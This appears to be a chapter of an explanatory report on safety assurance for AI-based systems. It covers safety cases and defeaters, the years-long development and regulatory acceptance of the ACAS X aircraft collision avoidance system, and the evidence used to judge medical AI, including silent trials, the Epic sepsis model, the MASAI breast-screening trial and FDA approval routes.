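Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is convincing when the team starts the case early enough to change the design, but not when someone writes it a month before launch.

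Bloomfield and Rushby propose several remedies under the name Assurance 2.0. The most direct is to write down doubts, called defeaters, and attach each one to the part of the argument it challenges. One defeater for the stop-sign detector might be "the German pictures include no temporary British stop signs". The team has to refute it with evidence or accept it as a remaining risk. Defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer can see which doubts the team considered.

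A team can also begin with the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. Or it can have other people write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend independent reviewers with different views, since the people who wrote an argument may not think of the most damaging doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) continues work on these methods and covers ways to describe and manage defeaters.

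### Gaps that reviewers miss

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They attribute the failures that did occur to the requirements themselves or to the hazard analysis behind them, which suggests that the worst gaps are there. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. A reviewer of the stop-sign detector could likewise check every test score and still overlook that nobody had considered a sign held by a crossing guard.

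Assurance 2.0 is designed to expose such gaps by making each step of the argument deductive, meaning that the smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one. Suppose a team claims that the detector works in all expected weather because it works in rain, fog and glare. That conclusion follows only if the car will meet no other weather. Assurance 2.0 requires the team to state this assumption as a separate claim, where a reviewer can easily see that it leaves out snow. Paterson and colleagues' illustrative list of conditions also leaves out snow.

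The deductive steps that add this rigour can require additional evidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledged in *Assurance 2.0*. They also can't ensure that people think of every hazard. A reviewer who has never considered a crossing guard's sign may accept the claim that the list of signs is complete.

### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case has to support both a claim about how safe the system is and a level of confidence in that claim. For instance, an assessor might be 95% confident that the detector misses at most one sign in 500. The difficulty is working out how confident to be in the whole argument, given the confidence in each part.

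One cautious method is to add up the doubts about each claim. Suppose the argument needs six claims to be true, one from each AMLAS stage, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. The total doubt could be as high as 6 × 5%, or 30%, so confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 70%. To be 95% confident overall, the assessor would need more than 99% confidence in each claim. The arithmetic is sound when the argument is deductive, but the percentages are still expert judgements.

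Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask how much each piece of evidence should change their minds. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the detector works in fog. The detector has a 99% chance of passing a clear-weather test if it works in fog, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. A pass should raise the assessor's confidence only to 51%. If those chances were 95% and 10%, as they might be for a test in fog, a pass should raise it to about 90%. Even a large number of test reports may therefore add very little confidence.

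Bloomfield and Rushby argue that random tests, robustness checks and deliberate attempts to provoke failures give very little confidence in learned components, because nobody understands in detail how the neural network works. They recommend protecting the system with a guard, a simpler component that checks the network's output and that engineers can verify thoroughly. A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is hard to achieve when a car has to detect a stop sign, because the guard may need to see the sign too. A second detector developed separately would probably make the car safer but, like a runtime monitor, it might fail in the same conditions as the first. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should aim for the safe use of AI rather than for safe AI.

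### Do safety cases lead to better decisions?

There is little direct evidence that AMLAS or defeaters lead to better safety decisions. Paterson and colleagues show that teams in several fields can follow AMLAS, but they don't compare those teams' decisions with the decisions of teams that didn't use it. In further case studies, they will assess qualitatively whether the method is practical and produces a clear argument. Bloomfield and Rushby draw on long experience with critical systems, but give no figures for how often reviewers miss gaps or how many more they find with defeaters.

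Researchers could test whether safety cases help reviewers by giving two groups the same evidence, with some planted faults, and organising it as a safety case for only one group. They could then compare how many faults each group found and how often it approved an unsafe system. A second comparison could show whether defeaters help.

Such a test would also help settle how much of a safety case AI should write. In the slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether AI would do any better, and suggests that people sometimes produce good cases because they struggle with them. If the main benefit comes from engineers working through the hazards, a language model that drafts the whole argument could remove that benefit and still produce a convincing document. Using a model to look for defeaters carries less of this risk, because the engineers still have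 to answer each doubt.

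## How did university research become an accepted aircraft collision avoidance system?

Evidence about safety has to reach someone who can act on it. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is an example of this happening, from first concept to official acceptance. Mykel Kochenderfer, then at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, proposed the concept in 2008. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, accepted the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2022, and the European Union did so in 2025.

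The system is a last resort when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It first gives a traffic alert, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If a collision seems likely, it gives a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, descend or level off. Pilots follow the advisory even if a controller has told them to do something else.

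### Rules that took years to change

The older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) does the same job with hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains its main steps. TCAS first calculates how close the two aircraft will come if both keep flying in a straight line. It then compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. Finally, it chooses the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. Many further rules deal with exceptions, such as uncertain sensor data.

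Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow the advisories. But *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations. Frequent unnecessary alerts can make pilots trust the system less.

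The rules are also hard to correct. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both descended because the first crew followed a controller's instruction instead. The flaw behind this, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), was that the version of TCAS then in use did not reverse its advice when two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude as both climbed or descended. Investigators found eight more such cases in European airspace over the next five years. The corrected version, 7.1, did not become mandatory in Europe until December 2015. Holland and colleagues say that it contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, because altering one rule can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

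### Replacing the rules with a table

ACAS X uses a large table that lists the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation. A computer calculates the table before the system flies, using an explicit model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond, rather than training a neural network on examples.

The designers choose the penalties. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports a simplified version in which a near mid-air collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. Suppose staying silent leaves a 5% chance of a near mid-air collision, and telling the pilot to climb reduces it to 1%. The expected penalty for staying silent is 0.05. The expected penalty for the climb is 0.02, made up of 0.01 for the alert and 0.01 for the remaining risk, so the system alerts. If staying silent carried only a 0.5% risk, its expected penalty would be 0.005, which is less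 than the penalty for an alert, and the system would stay silent.

The computer works out these costs backwards in time, using a technique called dynamic programming. It starts at the moment the aircraft pass each other and assigns a cost to every possible outcome. For each situation one second earlier, it averages the costs of what could happen next under each advisory and stores the results. It then moves back another second and repeats the calculation.

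Aerospace America's *Examining the aerospace industry’s next-generation software* says that the table covers the last 40 seconds and contains 4.5 million situations. Five values define each situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the advisory already in force.

During a flight, the system looks up the costs every second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it weights several possible situations by their probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is slightly below and a 30% chance that it is slightly above. A climb might have a cost of 0.02 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.134. If the costs of a descent are 0.30 and 0.01, the average is 0.213, so the system advises a climb.

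Developers can change the system's behaviour by changing the costs and recalculating the table. By 2017, this took 10 to 15 minutes on a desktop computer, but they still had to test every new table.

### Turning radar tracks into test encounters

Near mid-air collisions are too rare for researchers to collect enough real ones, so they generate realistic encounters with a statistical encounter model. Lincoln Laboratory built its model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers found pairs of aircraft that had come close to each other and recorded values such as their altitude and speed. They then fitted two Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another. One network generates the starting situation, and the other generates each later step from the one before.

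These dependencies keep the encounters realistic. Aircraft at high altitudes tend to fly faster, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce many unlikely flights. When a controller is in contact with the aircraft, the movements of the two aircraft are also related, so the model generates both paths together. For aircraft flying visually without a controller's help, researchers can generate the paths separately and combine them.

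TCAS itself complicates the data. If pilots followed an advisory, the radar track shows the avoidance manoeuvre and not what would have happened without it. Before fitting its own model, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, removed the effect of each advisory recorded in the radar data.

### Measuring risk against TCAS

The main safety measure counts near mid-air collisions, using the same 500-foot and 100-foot limits as the adaptive stress tests. This definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues say fewer than one in ten of these events would be actual collisions.

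The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose a set of simulated encounters produces 10,000 near mid-air collisions when no aircraft has a system. The risk ratios that Holland and colleagues published in 2013 would then give these results:

| System | Near mid-air collisions it fails to prevent | New ones it causes | Published total |
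|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| TCAS | 190 | 162 | 360 |
| ACAS X | 67 | 81 | 148 |

The two TCAS figures add up to slightly less than its published total. The risk ratio is 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. Separating the two kinds of failure matters because a system can prevent most collisions and still endanger some aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

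The FAA, the US aviation regulator, typically sets an absolute limit for aircraft components, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For collision avoidance systems, it measures relative risk. This makes the evidence much easier to gather, because researchers can simulate close encounters alone, without knowing how often they occur. They can also run the systems being compared on the same encounters. But relative risk doesn't show how many collisions will happen each year, which also depends on traffic and on whether pilots follow the advisories.

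### What 15 months of tuning changed

A system that alerted pilots constantly could have an excellent risk ratio but still be useless in practice, so Holland and colleagues also measured how often ACAS X interrupted normal flights and whether pilots were likely to accept its advice. They simulated more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts around busy US airports. Over 15 months, the team produced nine versions of the table, aiming to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

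All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, but the recorded encounters revealed serious problems in the early ones. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. It also issued 54% more advisories that told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to do.

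The computer had correctly minimised the penalties it was given, but those penalties did not reflect what pilots needed. The team increased the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second reversal infinite. It also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. By the ninth version, ACAS X reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS and issued 53% fewer altitude-crossing advisories. The number of disruptive climb and descend advisories fell by 28%. The paper gives two figures for the overall reduction in alerts, 50% and 59%.

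ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure. It strengthened its initial advisory 6% more often, because it tended to begin with milder advice. The team accepted this in return for fewer disruptive manoeuvres.

The nine versions were also tested on encounters from the same sources, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting the system to those encounters. Tests not used in the tuning were therefore important. Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search successive prototypes for failures, and reported the failures to the developers.

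### From the simulator to airline pilots

Flight tests showed how the system behaved with real sensors, aircraft and crews. Katz and colleagues report that the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. The team used the data to help correct and validate the simulator. The flights also revealed several performance problems and let the developers learn what pilots thought of the alerts.

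These flights could not measure how often a rare failure occurs. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample with no failures, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about one in 90. The team also had to choose encounters in which the aircraft would stay safely apart whatever the system did. The flights were therefore most useful for checking the simulator, which could test the system in millions of more dangerous encounters.

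In the next stage, airline pilots used ACAS Xa for nine months on flights across the United States, in unscripted traffic. This evaluation showed that the traffic alerts needed changes and the software that tracks other aircraft needed adjusting. Both problems had remained after years of simulation and the scripted flights.

TCAS had gone through a similar process in the 1980s. Engineers installed prototypes on two Boeing 727s in regular service but put the displays where only trained observers could see them. This was a silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases without affecting any decision. Later trials with a limited number of aircraft revealed surveillance problems and led to several changes to the alerts.

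### The route through the committees and regulators

The design team regularly presented its results to committees at RTCA, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart. The committees included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions representing pilots and controllers. Other organisations could evaluate the system independently and present their findings at the same meetings. The committees had to reach a consensus before publishing anything.

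In 2018, they published performance standards for ACAS Xa. The standards set out the required performance, how to test it, and the decision logic as computer code. Every manufacturer therefore works from the same logic. With TCAS, each one had to turn a complicated set of written rules into its own software.

The FAA then issued a technical standard order, TSO-C219, which sets out how to build equipment that meets the standard. Before an airline can install the equipment on a particular type of aircraft, a manufacturer must also show that it works safely on that type and receive a certificate for the installation. Separate guidance covers pilot training and controller procedures.

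ICAO accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 in November 2022. In February 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed large aircraft in European airspace to carry either system. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, had said in a draft of the regulation that ACAS Xa was the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace.

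### What the European evaluation added

Before Europe accepted ACAS Xa, EUROCONTROL tested it for EASA. Its encounter model used more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, and its simulations represented about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) confirmed that ACAS Xa was safer than TCAS overall, but when pilots followed the advisories, the improvement was smaller than the American figures had suggested.

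| Evaluation | Safety gain over TCAS | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues, ninth version | 59% | 50% or 59% |
| FAA project results from 2014, reported by Rosenkrans | 40% to 60% | 30% to 40% |
| EUROCONTROL, pilots follow the advisories | 16% to 24% | About 60% |
| EUROCONTROL, one pilot does not | About 47% | Not stated |

These studies differed in their ACAS X versions, traffic and sensor data, so the table can't show why the safety gains differ. It does show that a safety gain measured with one encounter model is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

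EUROCONTROL also found cases where TCAS did better. TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa gave an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The missed encounters all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety in the simulations. In encounters where only one aircraft had a system, ACAS Xa failed 104 times to give a traffic alert at least five seconds before an advisory, compared with 71 times for TCAS.

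EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system, explaining these differences in pilot training, and monitoring the system in service. Monitoring was necessary because the encounter model described mainly traffic from 2015 and 2016, and future traffic could create situations that were not in the model.

### Evidence after approval

TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory, so researchers and regulators can study these messages alongside radar data on nearby aircraft. The ACAS X developers had already learned from this monitoring where TCAS gave unnecessary alerts. The standards committees can also change the design as problems emerge. They published a revised standard in June 2023 with changes proposed during the first implementations, as Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance* reports.

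There is little public evidence yet about how ACAS Xa performs in airline service. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL said it was unclear when the first aircraft with the system would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and equipment might not be available. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, wrote in 2026 that commercial aircraft were already using it, but did not say how many or report any safety results. The evidence for ACAS Xa therefore still comes mainly from simulation and tests before deployment.

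In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues say TCAS worked as intended, but the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters. A US bill would set up a committee to consider requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*. Staff at the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, have warned that the bill may be too prescriptive and could hinder the system's introduction.

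### Why regulators could accept it

The FAA began funding formal research in 2009 and supported the project through development, testing and standardisation. A university laboratory could hardly have organised nine months of airline flights on its own. Long-term funding also gave the developers time to correct problems that appeared late. The first standard came about ten years after the original concept, and European approval took another seven.

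This arrangement made the evidence less independent. The FAA paid for the system and also had to approve it, while Lincoln Laboratory helped design it and built the main encounter model. EUROCONTROL provided a valuable check with its own radar data and simulator. But it based the structure of its encounter model on Lincoln Laboratory's, and Lincoln Laboratory was one of two outside organisations that checked samples of the encounters. A mistake in the shared approach could have affected both evaluations.

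Shared data and a clear definition of failure made disagreements easier to resolve, because two teams could run the same encounter and agree on whether it was a near mid-air collision. Lincoln Laboratory and its partners also made many of their encounter models public. The committees could compare the new system with TCAS, a working system, so they did not have to decide from first principles how safe the new one should be.

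The table was also unusually easy to inspect. Its 4.5 million entries were too many to read one by one, but engineers could fix three of the five values and plot how the advice varied with the other two. These plots showed, for example, that ACAS X did not alert when two level aircraft were 500 feet apart in altitude, while TCAS always alerted. The table does not change during use, so a test result remains relevant until someone issues a new version.

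No one has compared similar projects with and without these conditions, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. The late discovery of problems in the tracking software also shows that an open table was not enough, because the rest of the system had to work too.

### What is missing for images and text

Engineers can't plot a stop-sign detector's response to every combination of pixels, and they have no model of everything a camera might see that is comparable to the radar-based model of aircraft encounters. They could still define a measurable failure, such as a car entering a junction without stopping, and share records of such failures. They could also use human drivers for comparison, although drivers vary much more than copies of TCAS.

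Even defining failure is difficult for a language model. Two evaluators may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and the same answer may be safe for one user and dangerous for another. Past conversations are also less useful for predicting future ones than past flights are for predicting future flights, because people find new uses for a model and change their requests in response to its answers. Companies often replace models long before a testing process as slow as aviation's could finish.

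A learned system can be hard to assure even when most of the favourable conditions are present. The neural networks that researchers built to compress the drone version of the ACAS X tables had a few clearly defined inputs, a measurable failure and an original table for comparison, but researchers using formal methods still found simulated collisions. Bianco says current onboard systems use this kind of compression, but Katz and colleagues describe it as research. They expect that certifying neural networks will require new processes that cover the whole system around the network.

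## What evidence shows that a medical AI system is ready for patients?

Engineers tested the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X in millions of simulated encounters before it guided an airliner. No simulator reproduces patients nearly as well, so developers usually test a medical system on past patients' records first, and then on current patients. They try to find each kind of error while the system can still do little harm.

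### Measuring how often a result is right

Suppose a program reads scans to look for a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely the result is to be right. This probability is called the positive predictive value, and it also depends on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people tested.

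If the sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, 1,000 scans give these results:

| | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 450 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 500 | 980 |
| False positive results | 50 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500 (90%) | 18 of 116 (about 16%) |

A developer who tests a medical AI system on equal numbers of sick and healthy people can report that 90% of its positive results are right, but most of its positive results may be wrong in a screening clinic, where far fewer people are sick.

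Many systems give each patient a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not take prevalence into account, so a system with a high AUC can have a low positive predictive value when the disease is rare.

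Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. A system that predicts twice each patient's true risk is badly calibrated, but the doubling leaves its AUC unchanged because the patients stay in the same order.

### Five steps, and the errors they catch

| Step | What researchers do | Error it can catch |
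|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the model on stored records that it did not learn from | The model memorised its training examples |
| External validation | Run it on data from places or people that played no part in its development | The model depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or habits |
| Silent trial | Run it on live cases and hide the output from clinicians | Live data arrive late, in another format or from different kinds of patient |
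| Prospective study in use | Let clinicians use the output and follow what happens | Clinicians ignore the output, trust it too much or get too many alerts |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the system | Results improved for some other reason, such as extra staff |

A silent trial can reveal faults that nobody suspected. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 in a retrospective test but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed when only 136 were.

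The researchers first noticed that the new patients were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, but adjusting the model for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG files and the new images were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was above 0.9.

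Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led from the university found no clear guidelines for them. A silent trial also can't show whether the system helps anyone, because no clinician acts on the system's output. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should start from the patient outcome they want to improve and work backwards to the model. It recommends silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, which are expensive.

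### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted first

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to warn clinicians of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were poor:

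- The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.
- The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.
- It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of these were for patients who had sepsis.
- It picked out 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

The two AUCs differed largely because Epic and the validation team defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Singh considered this definition too imprecise to be clinically useful, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

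Another Michigan study tested whether the model's predictions added to what clinicians already knew. The researchers used records for 77,000 adults and measured how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports 87% for predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Clinicians order a blood culture when they already suspect an infection, so the model seems to have relied partly on their suspicions. A retrospective test that includes data from after clinicians suspect an infection can overstate how early a model warns of sepsis.

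*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across all the external validations.

### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage together with signs that clinicians suspect an infection. Epic says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. The new version combines many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula, and hospitals can train it on their own records.

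*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. The new model did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new model's AUC fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

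The new model's results still varied a lot between sites:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

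The last row matters because the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, so the other figures exclude some cases in which the model couldn't have helped. Staff would also still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours.

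Another weakness of the study is that the model's alerts could help make its predictions correct. An alert can prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the Sepsis-3 definition. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect unlikely.

A silent trial avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts and nearby, without showing clinicians the scores. They judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis that American hospitals use. The AUC was 0.89 for the research definition (Sepsis-3), 0.94 for the quality-reporting definition and 0.85 for the public health definition. Far fewer patients met the quality-reporting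 definition, so its positive predictive value was only about 7%, compared with 11% for Sepsis-3, despite its higher AUC.

Dutta and colleagues also found that the model was poorly calibrated. At least half of its alerts were false, however high they set the threshold. For Sepsis-3, the AUC held up when they used only predictions from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. It dropped to 0.75 for predictions from before the first lactate test, which is another sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. Some of the new model's accuracy may therefore still depend on clinicians' suspicions.

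Neither study measured whether the new model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests any benefit from Epic's sepsis software. That study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. But the researchers identified cases from billing codes, and staff paying more attention to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases. The death rate among diagnosed patients would then fall even if no more patients survived. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

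### A randomised trial of breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), led from Lund University, tested whether AI could safely replace some of that reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

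The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which no fewer cancers were detected in the AI group than in the other group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

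*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which count interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

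| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin, in this case 20% for interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. But the interval includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. The trial included more than 100,000 women, but the two groups differed by only about 11 interval cancers.

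AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may help some women, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, doesn't separate the two because finding harmless cancers raises it too. The European panel sees a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round would be better evidence, since fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group then if AI had found them earlier.

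Gommers and colleagues say screening programmes may consider adopting AI-supported reading. In its July 2026 position paper, the European panel says the trial confirms the role of AI in the future of screening. This is expert advice, and each national programme still has to decide for itself.

A programme that adopts the software now may get a different version from the one tested in MASAI, which was version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and both versions gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers. These results are reassuring, but they are retrospective, and no one has repeated the randomised trial with version 2.1.

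### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as medical devices. In the most common route to market, called 510(k), the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, with the same intended use and similar safety and effectiveness. This often doesn't require a clinical trial. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

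Comparing ACAS X with TCAS made evidence easier to gather, and comparing a new product with an older device does the same in a 510(k) application. But TCAS had been in service for decades, while the older device may have little clinical evidence of its own. The new product can be equivalent to it without anyone having shown that either helps patients.

A retrained model needs new evidence. Its maker can prepare for this by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the expected changes, the tests each must pass, and their effect on benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a scan reader might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the update only if sensitivity stays above 90% on a separate test set. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker doesn't need a new application for each change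 the plan covers. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025.

The FDA's broader guidance for AI devices is still a draft. The 67-page document dates from January 2025 and covers data, risks and the user interface throughout a product's life, as Al-Faruque (2025) describes in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. On 1 October 2026, the FDA made finalising the guidance one of its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It was previously on a list of lower priorities.

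The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images and can respond to requests that its makers never tested. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) to ask how such devices should be assessed before and after release. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A tool that gives patients general information would rank low on both, and one that starts clinical orders by itself would rank high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes this scheme in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) and supports it but wants it refined. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

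### The evidence behind products on sale

Permission to sell a device doesn't show a hospital how many of the five steps its maker has completed. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists the published evidence for products that analyse images of the eye in Europe, Australia and America. It varies widely:

| Product | Strongest published study | External validation |
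|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Randomised trial | Several countries |
| SELENA+ | Silent trial | Four countries |
| AEYE-DS | Prospective observational study | One country |
| OphtAI | Retrospective study | None |
| DeepDee | None | None |

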